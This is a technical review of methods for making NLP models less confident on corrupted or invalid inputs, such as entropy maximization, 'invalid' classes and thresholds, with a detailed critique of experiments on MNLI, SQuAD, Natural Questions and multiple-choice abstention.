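Label smoothing changes the training targets. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) writes the target for label k as

(1 − ε)qₖ + ε/K

where qₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, K is the number of labels and ε is a small number. With three labels and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others, so pushing confidence above 0.933 makes the training score worse.

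Focal loss does not change the targets but gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. If p is the probability of the correct label, the usual loss is −log p, and focal loss multiplies it by a power of 1 − p. With a power of 2, an example at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 and one at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, so becoming more confident about easy examples lowers the loss much less than it otherwise would. The third method was temperature scaling.

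| Method, on MNLI | Clean accuracy | ECE on clean data | Agreement after word-order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.31% | 0.11 | 82.35% |
| Label smoothing | 86.89% | 0.06 | 81.85% |
| Focal loss | 86.98% | 0.05 | 80.39% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.31% | 0.09 | 81.49% |

All three methods reduced calibration error on clean text, and none reduced agreement by more than two points. For the other two families of transformation, agreement changed by less than 1.5 points.

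Agreement is a poor test of temperature scaling, though, because scaling never changes a model's answers. The small difference in the table must have another cause, such as a different random shuffle. A better test is whether calibrated confidence is low enough on scrambled text to distinguish it from normal text. The first of the three remedies below depends on this.

### Three remedies

As a first remedy, the researchers calibrated the ordinary model with temperature scaling and declared an input invalid if the highest label probability fell below a threshold θ. They chose θ on held-out data by searching between 1/N, the lowest value that the highest probability can take with N labels, and 1.

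The second is entropy maximization. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they trained for three more passes through the data with a second term for invalid examples. The paper prints the objective as

L = L_D + λH_D′

where L_D is the usual loss on the clean examples D, H_D′ is the entropy of the model's output on the invalid examples D′, and λ, which they set to 0.1, weighs the second term. Training makes L as small as possible, so a plus sign would reduce the entropy and make the model more confident on nonsense. The stated aim requires L_D − λH_D′. The code presumably had the sign right, since agreement on invalid examples fell to an average of 35% and uncertainty rose. This model has no way of rejecting an input, so they added a threshold to it as well.

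The third remedy adds an "invalid" label and trains the model to choose it for transformed text. It works like the "no answer" position that Devlin and colleagues added to BERT for SQuAD 2.0.

In each cell of the next table, the first number is accuracy on clean data and the second is the percentage of invalid inputs the model caught.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Threshold alone | Entropy maximization plus threshold | "Invalid" class |
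|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 / 57.95 | 86.11 / 89.22 | 85.44 / 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 88.01 / 54.68 | 89.65 / 93.54 | 90.88 / 98.41 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 90.25 / 29.20 | 90.29 / 88.72 | 90.08 / 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 89.46 / 36.82 | 88.24 / 99.43 | 88.73 / 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 / 35.79 | 92.66 / 95.41 | 92.78 / 96.35 |

A threshold lowers accuracy on clean text even though it doesn't alter the network. If the threshold θ is 0.75 and the model gives the correct label of a clean example a probability of 0.70, the system calls the example invalid, which counts as an error. On MNLI, such rejections reduced accuracy from 87.31% to 83.40%. The drop is this large because the ordinary model is nearly as confident on scrambled text as on clean text, so any θ that catches much of the scrambled text also rejects some clean text. Entropy maximization widens the gap in confidence,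 so a threshold set within that gap lowers clean accuracy less.

The 1.2 points lost on MNLI under entropy maximization therefore can't all be due to the training. Sinha and colleagues used the same idea without a threshold. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI with one randomly ordered copy of each example and maximized the entropy on the copies. (Their printed formula also has a sign problem and makes sense only if "argmin" is read as "argmax".) Accuracy on clean MNLI rose from 90.5% to 90.8%. However, they trained against shuffling alone, and training to reject nine kinds of damage may reduce clean accuracy more.

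Their strict test of sensitivity made 100 random orderings of each test example and counted the example if the model labelled any of them correctly. The share of examples counted fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. They see room for improvement because the figure isn't close to zero, but a model that gave every scrambled pair the same label would also score about a third, since each label is correct for about a third of the pairs. A model guessing at random would score nearly 100%, because at least one of its 100 guesses would almost certainly be right. So 32.8% suggests that the trained model gave nearly all scrambled pairs the same label, and the test doesn't measure how confident it was.

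Gupta and colleagues judge the "invalid" class to be the best of their remedies. On SNLI, MRPC and SST-2, it catches more nonsense than entropy maximization and is more accurate on clean inputs. On MNLI and QQP, it catches more nonsense but is slightly less accurate on clean inputs, so the better choice depends on how much nonsense a system receives. If every error counts the same, the "invalid" class is better on MNLI only when more than about 8% of the inputs are scrambled.

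Training and test examples came from the same nine transformations, which favours both methods that learn from invalid text. When the researchers trained the "invalid" class on one transformation and tested it on the others, some of the benefit carried over.

Entropy maximization lowers the model's confidence in its answer, whereas an "invalid" label classifies the text and doesn't indicate how likely the model's best guess was to be right.

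### Multiple-choice questions with no correct choice

The same problem also arises in multiple-choice question answering, where either the question or the choices can be damaged. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system*, tested a larger RoBERTa model on two datasets. In HellaSwag, the model must choose which of four sentences continues a description. The right choice is the real next sentence, and the others are machine-generated to fool models. Social IQA has three-choice questions about everyday social situations. The model averaged more than 80% accuracy on intact questions.

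They used three probes, each of which leaves the model without a correct choice:

- No-Question deletes the question and any text that comes with it.
- Wrong-Question substitutes the question from an unrelated example.
- No-Right-Answer keeps the question and replaces the correct choice with one from an unrelated example.

An ideal model would then give every choice the same probability. For the first two probes, they measured how often the model still selected the originally correct choice, which they call pseudo-accuracy. On HellaSwag, it was 66% with no question and 61% with the wrong question, where chance is 25%. On Social IQA, where chance is 33%, it was 46% and 40%.

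A score of 66% without the question means the model can often find the answer from the choices alone, perhaps because the real sentence differs in style from the machine-written ones. Confidence based on such clues can be well calibrated on the original dataset. With the wrong question, the real sentence is no longer the correct answer, yet the model selected it almost as often.

Under No-Right-Answer, the model's confidence moved to another wrong choice. On HellaSwag the correct choice had an average probability of 0.78, and its unrelated replacement got 0.20, slightly less than an even share. The spread of the probabilities hardly changed, from 0.36 to 0.31, so most of the confidence must have gone to one of the remaining choices. Shen and Kejriwal suggest it was the one that looked most like the question. (They call the spread a variance, but four probabilities that sum to one can't have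 a variance above 0.25, so these are probably standard deviations.)

They also sorted each example into one of four types of shift by comparing the average confidence in the originally incorrect choices with what it was before the change and what it would be under random confidence.

| Type of shift | Differs from before the change | Differs from random |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | yes | no |
| Hybrid | no | no |
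| Conservative | no | yes |
| Deviated | yes | yes |

The ideal model would show random-like shifts, but these made up less than 8% of cases for every probe and dataset. Hybrid shifts were the most common, reaching 82.2% on HellaSwag and 89.3% on Social IQA under No-Right-Answer. This measure is weak evidence because each example has only three originally incorrect choices, or two in Social IQA. Shifts are labelled hybrid when a significance test finds no difference, and a test on so few values will seldom find one.

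In a more practical test, the researchers checked whether confidence could be used to detect damaged examples. They mixed intact and damaged examples in equal parts and classified an example as damaged if its highest probability fell below a threshold. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, where guessing would get 50%. The threshold alone also performed poorly on scrambled sentences.

In a follow-up, *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) trained a separate classifier to detect damaged examples. Its features included the model's confidences and the similarity between the question and each choice. Across four datasets, its accuracy was 63% to 94% on the kind of damage it was trained on. When it was trained on wrong questions and tested on missing answers, or the reverse, its accuracy was 62% to 90%, and the average fell by 9 points.

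### Missing answers and current language models

Language models that generate text can decline to choose an option. When Shen and Kejriwal gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 200 HellaSwag examples without the question, it provided no confidence scores for 54% of them. More recent models still choose a wrong option fairly often when the right one is missing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested this by removing the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions. The prompt told the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 9.9% of the questions, GPT-5 on 11.6%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 20.7% and GPT-4.1-nano on 52.2%.

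Gaps in the models' mathematical knowledge explain little of this. On questions that each model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, the rates were still 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Changing the penalty made little difference, but the instruction mattered a lot. When the instruction did not include an explicit statement that there might be no valid option, the rate for Gemini 3.0 Flash on such questions rose from 9.1% to more than 31%.

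Kim and Jung measured abstention but not confidence. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports both abstention and confidence for models that choose answers from a list. When no choice was correct, average confidence was 0.49 to 0.71 on questions from HotpotQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on two other datasets. Adding "none of the above" to the list gives a model an option similar to the "invalid" class, but the model isn't trained to use it. The models selected it for at least 93% of the lists of random choices. When the lists contained the example's own wrong choices, the models selected it for 79% to 88% of the HotpotQA lists but only 7% to 37% of those from ECtHR, a dataset of human rights cases.

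*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos. When the correct answer was not among the options, the models rarely gave "none of the above" more than a very small probability. They were almost as confident in a wrong option as they had been when the correct one was listed.

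## Training against four kinds of corrupted text, and the effect on other datasets

Entropy maximization made models less confident on reduced questions and scrambled sentences, with little loss of performance on clean data. For extractive question answering, Shinoda and colleagues tested its effect on ordinary questions from other datasets.

Models answer corrupted questions that people can't, and they do much worse on unfamiliar datasets, where people stay accurate. Shinoda and colleagues hypothesized that both happen because models rely on spurious features, patterns that go with right answers in the training data but not elsewhere. If so, a model that learned to use word order and the other features people rely on when reading should also do better on unfamiliar questions.

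They put the argument in terms of the fall in the probability of the model's original answer,

d = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x_σ)

where x_σ is the input x after a perturbation σ. Ordinary training raises the first probability and entropy maximization lowers the second, so d should grow. They expected a model with a larger d to be using the removed feature to find its answers.

That last step is open to doubt, because a model could also increase d by learning to detect damage and flatten its output, while reading intact passages as before. The experiment can't separate these possibilities directly, but they should produce different results on other datasets. A model that reads better should improve on them, while one that only detects damage should not improve and should do worse wherever ordinary text triggers its detection.

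### Choosing the perturbations

The perturbations come from *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019). To find out which reading skills the standard datasets require, they paired twelve skills with twelve ways of damaging text. If a model still answers a question correctly after the damage, the question doesn't require the skill paired with that damage. A failure is less informative, because a different model might have succeeded.

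They fine-tuned BERT-large on clean SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on corrupted copies. For some kinds of corruption, they also trained a model on the corrupted text.

| Damage to SQuAD | F1, trained on clean text | F1, trained on the same damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | – |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | not tested |
| Function words removed from the passage | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
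| All words of the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 68.0 |
| Question removed | 12.0 | not tested |

Shinoda and colleagues chose four perturbations, and matched each to something a human reader needs:

- Deleting all function words removes the words that hold a sentence together.
- Deleting the question removes what the reader is supposed to look for.
- Shuffling the words within each sentence removes syntax. The words of the answer stay together, so that the answer can still be marked.
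- Shuffling the order of the sentences removes the relations between them.

They say they chose these corruptions because models are relatively insensitive to them. That is true of shuffled sentences, but removing the question lowered BERT-large's score by nearly 80 points.

Shinoda and colleagues used harsher versions of the two word-level perturbations than Sugawara and colleagues had. Sugawara and colleagues left the question intact, replaced each deleted word with a placeholder, and shuffled runs of words as long as the answer, so with a three-word answer many three-word phrases survived. Shinoda and colleagues deleted or shuffled words in the question too. BERT-base scored 26.5 on their shuffled words, compared with 62.1 for BERT-large in the earlier experiment, and the harsher shuffling probably explains more of that gap than the smaller model does.

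Estimates of how much evidence survives also depend on what people are asked to do. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 SQuAD questions that their model had answered correctly and asked annotators whether the damaged passage still gave reasonable grounds for an answer. It did for all 20 when function words were missing and for 14 when words were out of order within sentences. Shinoda and colleagues' crowdworkers did far worse, but they had to find the answers themselves, and their questions were damaged too. The right-hand column of the table gives stronger evidence that information survives. A model trained on shuffled sentences scored 82.4, so those passages still contained most of what it needed. An entropy term that pushes the model toward a uniform distribution over answers treats these passages as if they contained no useful information.

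### The loss for one perturbation and for four

For a single perturbation σ, training minimizes

L = L_ce − λ_σ H(Y | X_σ)

where L_ce is the usual loss on clean questions and H(Y | X_σ) is the average entropy on the corrupted ones, with weight λ_σ. This is the objective of Feng and colleagues, written as a loss. To train against all four perturbations together, Shinoda and colleagues subtracted one such term for each:

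L = L_ce − Σ_σ λ_σ H(Y | X_σ)

The entropy needs some care, because an extractive answer is a span. A passage of 384 tokens, the maximum in these experiments, contains 384 × 385 / 2 = 73,920 spans whose end doesn't come before their start, and going through them all at every training step would be slow. Shinoda and colleagues instead assumed that the start and end positions are independent once the input is given. The probability of a pair is then p(start) × p(end), its logarithm is a sum, and the entropy splits in two:

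H(Y | X_σ) = H(Y_start | X_σ) + H(Y_end | X_σ)

With 384 positions, each part can reach at most ln 384 ≈ 5.95 nats, so the maximum for the whole answer is 2 ln 384 ≈ 11.9 nats.

An entropy of H nats is what a model would have if it spread its probability evenly over e^H options, which makes the figures easier to picture. BERT's average of 1.38 nats on clean questions corresponds to about four pairs of start and end positions. The maximum corresponds to 384², or 147,456 pairs. (This is more than the number of real spans because the independence assumption also allows an end that comes before its start.)

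They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base for two passes through SQuAD 1.1, three times each with different random seeds. For each perturbation, they tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 and kept the weight that gave the best F1 on SQuAD's development set.

### Sensitivity before and after training

In the next table, each arrow runs from ordinary fine-tuning to training against all four perturbations. Entropy is in nats.

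| SQuAD questions | Human F1 | BERT F1 | BERT entropy | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.2 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 1.38 → 1.41 | 91.2 → 91.3 | 1.13 → 1.14 |
| No function words | 28.1 | 54.2 → 31.1 | 3.43 → 11.9 | 61.0 → 19.6 | 3.17 → 11.9 |
| No question | 0.1 | 10.2 → 7.9 | 7.03 → 11.9 | 11.3 → 8.9 | 8.29 → 11.9 |
| Words shuffled | 10.8 | 26.5 → 19.1 | 3.53 → 11.9 | 29.3 → 9.7 | 2.76 → 11.9 |
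| Sentences shuffled | 53.2 | 83.9 → 83.9 | 1.43 → 1.47 | 87.3 → 34.8 | 1.45 → 11.9 |

Before the special training, both models were already fairly uncertain when the question was missing. An entropy of 7.03 nats is equivalent to an even spread over about 1,100 pairs. The gap between people and models in that row also comes partly from the rules, because the crowdworkers could leave the answer blank but the models had to select something. Shuffled words show misplaced confidence more clearly. BERT's F1 was only 26.5, yet its entropy was equivalent to an even spread over about 34 pairs out of 147,456.

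Training raised the entropy to its maximum in every case except BERT on shuffled sentences, and scores on clean questions did not change. This is a success by the standard of the earlier experiments. But training went further than the aim of making models respond to corrupted text as people do, since RoBERTa now scored below the human readers on three of the four perturbations.

The F1 scores fell because an extractive model takes both its answer and its confidence from the same scores. The entropy term is largest when all the scores are equal, which leaves no highest-scoring position to choose as the answer. Unlike temperature scaling, entropy maximization can change which answer scores highest. The small differences that remain between the scores decide the answer, and nothing in the loss preserves those that favor the correct one.

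After training, BERT could still answer some questions without function words, scoring 31.1 at an entropy of 11.9. But RoBERTa lost 41 points on the same questions, more than half of which it had answered correctly before. Training lowered its confidence but also removed most of its correct guesses, whereas a person could have said "I'm not sure, but probably the Denver Broncos".

### Transfer from one perturbation to another

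Nobody can train against every kind of damage a model may meet, so it matters whether training against one kind helps with others. Shinoda and colleagues trained separate models on each perturbation and tested them on all four. These are the resulting entropies, in nats:

| Model and training | No function words | No question | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 3.43 | 7.03 | 3.53 | 1.43 |
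| BERT, function words deleted | 11.9 | 7.10 | 10.48 | 1.41 |
| BERT, question deleted | 3.69 | 11.9 | 4.31 | 1.41 |
| BERT, words shuffled | 11.87 | 7.43 | 11.9 | 1.41 |
| BERT, sentences shuffled | 3.65 | 7.94 | 3.82 | 1.48 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 3.17 | 8.29 | 2.76 | 1.45 |
| RoBERTa, function words deleted | 11.9 | 9.05 | 11.89 | 1.44 |
| RoBERTa, question deleted | 2.94 | 11.9 | 2.59 | 1.42 |
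| RoBERTa, words shuffled | 8.95 | 8.51 | 11.9 | 2.38 |
| RoBERTa, sentences shuffled | 2.27 | 9.08 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

They conclude that training often fails to transfer to unseen perturbations, but note partial transfer to shuffled words from both deleted function words and shuffled sentences. The table shows more transfer between deleted function words and shuffled words than they describe. In BERT, it was nearly complete in both directions. In RoBERTa, it was complete in one direction and substantial but erratic in the other, with a standard deviation of 2.74 nats between seeds.

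Training on deleted questions had almost no effect on other inputs. Training RoBERTa on shuffled sentences made it uncertain about shuffled words, but training it on shuffled words had little effect on its uncertainty about shuffled sentences.

This pattern fits a model that learns to detect specific signs of corruption. A general ability to detect insufficient evidence would have transferred more widely. Deleting function words and shuffling words both break up common short sequences such as "of the", so one detector could work for both. Removing the question leaves the passage intact, and a model can detect this from the question alone.

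Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report a similar limit in image classification. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines and gave it a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then put bottles and cans in the third class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble the two classes it was trained to tell apart.

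Higher entropy also didn't always lower F1 by much. After BERT trained against text with deleted function words, its entropy on shuffled words rose from 3.53 to 10.48 nats, but its F1 fell only from 26.5 to 24.2. At that entropy the distribution is very flat but not quite uniform, and the ranking of the scores had mostly stayed the same. Training directly on shuffled words lowered F1 to 16.2.

### BERT and the order of sentences

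BERT did not learn to be uncertain about shuffled sentences, even when they were the only corrupted text in its training. Its entropy rose from 1.43 to 1.48 nats on shuffled sentences and by the same 0.05 on clean passages.

The immediate reason is that the selected weight was 0.01, the smallest value available, which Shinoda and colleagues judged too small to raise the entropy. They also found that BERT's F1 scores on clean and shuffled passages were strongly correlated. They take this to mean that BERT can't tell the original order from a shuffled one.

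If that is right, the two parts of the loss conflicted directly. A model that can't distinguish shuffled passages from clean ones must give them about the same output, so any uncertainty it learns on shuffled passages also appears on clean ones. The objective then acts like the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues, which rewards entropy on the examples the model is supposed to answer. A large weight would have lowered clean F1, so selection by clean F1 ruled it out.

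Shinoda and colleagues suspect that BERT's pre-training is responsible. Besides predicting masked words, BERT was trained on next-sentence prediction, the task of judging whether one stretch of text followed another in the original document. *ALBERT* (2019) reports that a model can do this by recognising the topic, and that a model trained on this task performs at chance when judging whether two consecutive segments are in the right order. RoBERTa's pre-training omits this task.

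This explains why next-sentence prediction didn't teach BERT about order, but not why BERT couldn't learn it from thousands of shuffled passages during fine-tuning. RoBERTa also had far more pre-training than BERT, so one comparison between the two can't isolate the effect of the pre-training task.

### Clean SQuAD and five other datasets

The main test used the other five training datasets of the MRQA competition, none of which the models had seen. These are the F1 scores, with nothing in the questions or passages corrupted:

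| Model and training | SQuAD | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 91.2 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 30.7 |
| RoBERTa, function words deleted | 91.4 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa, question deleted | 91.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 31.5 |
| RoBERTa, words shuffled | 91.2 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 57.0 | 23.6 |
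| RoBERTa, sentences shuffled | 91.3 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 17.5 | 28.6 |
| RoBERTa, all four | 91.3 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 25.3 | 14.4 |
| BERT, ordinary | 88.0 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 27.3 |
| BERT, all four | 88.0 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 28.0 |

No kind of training clearly improved scores on any dataset. The largest gain in the table is 0.8 points, on SearchQA, where ordinary RoBERTa's scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 across seeds.

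RoBERTa trained against all four perturbations lost 36.5 points on Natural Questions and more than half its score on SearchQA. It lost nothing on HotpotQA, about one point on NewsQA and about two on TriviaQA. The average fall over the five datasets is 11 points, but nearly all of it comes from Natural Questions and SearchQA.

When models were trained on one perturbation at a time, shuffled sentences caused by far the largest drop on Natural Questions, bringing RoBERTa down to 17.5. Training on shuffled words lowered its score by about five points, and the other two perturbations had little effect. BERT, which had failed to learn anything from shuffled sentences, still scored 58.8 on Natural Questions after training on them.

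RoBERTa did somewhat better on Natural Questions after training against all four perturbations (25.3) than after training against shuffled sentences alone (17.5). It also kept more of its answers on SQuAD passages with shuffled sentences (34.8 against 17.0). These differences are uncertain, since each condition had three seeds and the results varied widely, but they are also what one would expect if RoBERTa had learned to treat many Natural Questions passages as if their sentences were shuffled.

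Training RoBERTa against shuffled words lowered its score on SearchQA by 7.1 points, against deleted function words by 3.9, and against shuffled sentences by 2.1. Training against deleted questions did not lower it. Training against all four together lowered it by 16.3 points, slightly more than the separate losses combined (13.1). RoBERTa scored poorly on SearchQA even without this training. For comparison, MRQA (2019) reports an F1 of 76.7 on SearchQA and 77.4 on Natural Questions for a BERT-base model trained on all six datasets.

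BERT's scores fell much less. The only sizable drop was on Natural Questions, from 59.1 to 56.2 after training on text with function words deleted and to 56.7 after training on text with shuffled words.

### Misleading sentences

The hypothesis also implied that the models should become more robust to misleading text. Shinoda and colleagues tested this with two adversarial versions of SQuAD, which add to the passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. AddOneSent picks this sentence at random from several candidates, while AddSent uses the candidate that most harms the model's performance.

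| Model and training | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 50.8 | 62.1 |
| BERT, all four | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa, all four | 61.9 | 71.4 |

Training against single perturbations changed these scores by +0.1 to −1.2 points, mostly within the variation between seeds. If the models had relied less on matching words between question and passage, they should have been more robust to such sentences. They were not, which is further evidence that they process intact text much as before.

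### Why clean F1 could not reveal the harm

All of these models performed well on clean SQuAD, with F1 ranging across the training schemes from 88.0 to 88.1 for BERT and from 91.2 to 91.4 for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa model that scored 17.5 on Natural Questions scored 91.3 on SQuAD, slightly higher than the ordinary RoBERTa, so anyone choosing between the two by clean F1 would have picked the one that did worse on Natural Questions.

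A model that can tell clean SQuAD text from corrupted SQuAD text can satisfy both terms of the loss. Natural Questions passages are neither, so the loss doesn't determine whether the model treats them as clean or corrupted. Clean F1 doesn't measure this either, because it covers only clean SQuAD text, which the loss already protects. Choosing λ by clean F1 therefore guards against only one failure, the one that occurred with BERT, where the model also becomes uncertain on clean passages that resemble corrupted ones.

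The variation between seeds fits this account. For RoBERTa on Natural Questions, the standard deviation rose from 0.39 points after ordinary training to 4.56 after training on all four perturbations, while on clean SQuAD it stayed below 0.1. The random seed mainly affected behaviour that the loss didn't constrain. A few hundred labelled questions from another source would have exposed the problem, but using them to choose the weight would mean that the source no longer counted as unseen.

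### Possible explanations

Shinoda and colleagues attribute the failure to how unnatural the perturbations are. Text without function words rarely appears in real datasets, so training a model to respond to it may not help with real questions. For future work, they suggest more natural changes, such as replacing masked words with plausible ones from a language model.

They cite *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) for the idea that corrupted inputs lie outside a model's training distribution. In that paper's simple example, someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then replaces a word with the mask symbol to see how much the word mattered. The symbol never occurred during fine-tuning, so the model hasn't learned how to classify it, and its output reflects its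 pre-training, settings and random seed.

They also showed that the way words are deleted affects accuracy, apart from the information lost. They removed the same words from the input in five ways, including masking them, cutting them out and setting their vectors to zero. On film-review phrases, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask symbol. Since the missing words were the same, the difference must come from how much the altered input differed from what the model was trained on.

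Unnaturalness can account for the lack of improvement, but it doesn't explain why RoBERTa collapsed on two datasets and did well on the other three. Passage length doesn't explain the difference either, since passages average 153 tokens in Natural Questions, close to SQuAD's 137, and 784 in TriviaQA. The source of the text can't be the reason, because Natural Questions comes from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does. If jumps between topics were enough to cause the collapse, they would have hurt HotpotQA, which joins two separate Wikipedia paragraphs.

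One hypothesis for the Natural Questions result is the text's unusual layout. Fisch and colleagues used the contents of one HTML element of a Wikipedia page as each passage. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) notes that HTML tags remain in the competition's version of the text, and *UniK-QA* (2020) notes that some of the dataset's answers are in tables. A model that has just learned to check whether sentences follow one another properly may mistake a table for shuffled text. The tags themselves do no harm, since the 2021 paper found that altering them made no measurable difference to ordinary models.

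A related possibility is that RoBERTa learned to detect traces of the editing. In the printed example of a shuffled passage, the parentheses have spaces on both sides, whereas in the original they are attached to the word "AFC". RoBERTa's tokens record such spaces, but BERT's do not. If the shuffled sentences had similar traces, RoBERTa could have used them to recognise the sentences without regard to order, while BERT could not have. Ordinary passages with odd spacing would then have triggered the same response in RoBERTa. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by retraining with uniform spacing.

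SearchQA may need a different explanation. Its passages are assembled from web text, as TriviaQA's are, yet TriviaQA lost only two points. SearchQA's questions, however, are clues from *Jeopardy!*, which are usually phrased as statements. They lack words like "who" and "which", and in that respect resemble questions whose function words have been deleted. This would fit with training against deleted function words and shuffled words doing the most damage on SearchQA, although Shinoda and colleagues did not examine this explanation.

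### The same trade-off in image classification

Image classifiers show a similar effect. Researchers often train them with outlier exposure, which uses nearly the same loss to teach a network to assign equal probability to every class when an image belongs to none of them. Li and colleagues trained two small networks on ten classes of image, one with outlier exposure and one without. The network trained with outlier exposure was better at detecting most kinds of images from outside these classes. However, its accuracy on altered images of the ten classes was more than 10% lower than the other network's, and it also did worse on unaltered images.

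Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, derive a lower limit on the harm. In simplified notation it is

loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √2 · √(R − ln K) − 2d

Shifted inputs are altered examples of the familiar classes, K is the number of classes, and R is the average penalty for uneven output on outliers. R reaches its minimum, ln K, when the output is perfectly even. C is a constant, and d measures how differently models of the given type can behave on the two kinds of input. As training pushes R down toward ln K, the square root shrinks and the lower limit on the loss rises. If d is large, the limit may be too low to be informative. If the model processes outliers and shifted inputs similarly, making it uncertain about outliers must also make it somewhat worse on shifted inputs.

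The theorem is about the loss, which rises even when correct answers only become less confident, but the experiments also found lower accuracy. Every tested method that trains for uncertainty on outliers did worse on noisy images than a network without such training, in some cases by about 15%.

In question answering, the corrupted SQuAD passages correspond to the outliers and Natural Questions to the shifted input. The theorem then suggests why training on the corrupted passages could worsen results on other datasets, but it can't predict which ones, because no one has measured d for them. Zhang and colleagues think the conflict is avoidable. They give the network separate measures of uncertainty for foreign images and for altered familiar ones, and report that it then detects the foreign images without losing accuracy on the altered ones.

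### What happened to confidence on the other datasets

For the five other datasets, Shinoda and colleagues report F1 but neither entropy nor any measure of calibration. The experiment therefore shows how the training affected generalization, which is the question in the paper's title, but not whether the models' confidence became more trustworthy.

RoBERTa's collapse on Natural Questions could have left it either underconfident or overconfident. If its output there became nearly even, as it did on shuffled SQuAD passages, a user could have seen that something was wrong and discarded the answers. The model would still have been poorly calibrated, but underconfident, because an even output gives each pair of positions a probability of about 0.0007%, and a model with an F1 of 25.3 is right far more often than that. If the model instead gave wrong spans high probability, the training had made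 it both less accurate and more overconfident.

On NewsQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where F1 hardly moved, calibration could still have improved or worsened.

### Keeping the original label

Hase and colleagues responded to unfamiliar inputs with nearly the opposite training. Their goal was to make explanations of text classifiers more reliable, which requires sensible predictions when words are missing. They added to every training batch a damaged copy of each example, keeping only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words at random, and trained the model to give the original label. (Where an example consisted of a question and a document, they removed words only from the document.)

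This training lowered accuracy on clean text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It improved BERT's accuracy at judging sentence pairs with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and nearly eliminated the large differences between ways of deleting words.

It may seem reckless to train a model to answer from 5% of the words, but the usual loss doesn't force it to be certain. Suppose that the remaining words are compatible with two labels, one of which is right in 60% of such cases. The average loss is

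−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the more common label. It is lowest at p = 0.6, which is also the calibrated value. With an entropy term and no label, the best value is 0.5 regardless of what the words still reveal. In principle, then, keeping the label teaches a model how much evidence is left, though a large network can still become overconfident by memorizing its training examples.

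Hase and colleagues worked on classification and measured accuracy and the quality of explanations, not calibration. Their result still shows that a model can learn to use what remains of a damaged text while performing slightly worse on clean data, whereas entropy maximization had trained RoBERTa to ignore the remaining text.

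## Corrupted text from which the answer can still be recovered

A damaged passage may still contain enough text to find the answer. One view is that a model should be unsure in such cases wherever human readers would be. The other is that its confidence should match its own accuracy on such inputs, however strange they look to a person.

### Human readers or the model's own accuracy

Shinoda and colleagues lean toward the first view, arguing that confident answers to invalid text may make a system less reliable in practice and that low confidence on such text may help it earn people's trust. When people struggle with text that a model answers confidently, the model may also be using a shortcut, and its confidence may be misplaced on other datasets.

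Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in SQuAD's questions and passages with a tag for its part of speech and a number, so that "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became "@noun27 @noun28 @noun29". BERT-large trained on this text reached an F1 of 61.2, presumably through the shortcut of matching tags that the question and passage shared. On HotpotQA, the same procedure gave an F1 of 56.4 when the passages held only relevant paragraphs, but 16.8 when they also held distracting ones. Confidence in answers found this way would be justified on SQuAD but badly misplaced on the full HotpotQA passages.

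The argument for the second view is that people need to know how likely an answer is to be right when deciding whether to accept it. If a model's confidence is lower than that probability, they will discard good answers. Shortcuts are a reason to measure accuracy on the kind of text a system will receive, but they don't justify low confidence where the answers are known to be mostly right.

SQuAD passages with their sentences in random order show how much the choice matters. BERT-base scored 83.9 F1 on them and people scored 53.2. Suppose, for simplicity, that 84% of BERT's answers were right and that it gave every answer the same confidence:

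| Confidence in every answer | Basis | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | The model's accuracy | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.53 | The human score | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Almost 0 | Maximum entropy | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Forcing BERT to maximum entropy on these passages would make it severely underconfident, as the entropy training did to RoBERTa.

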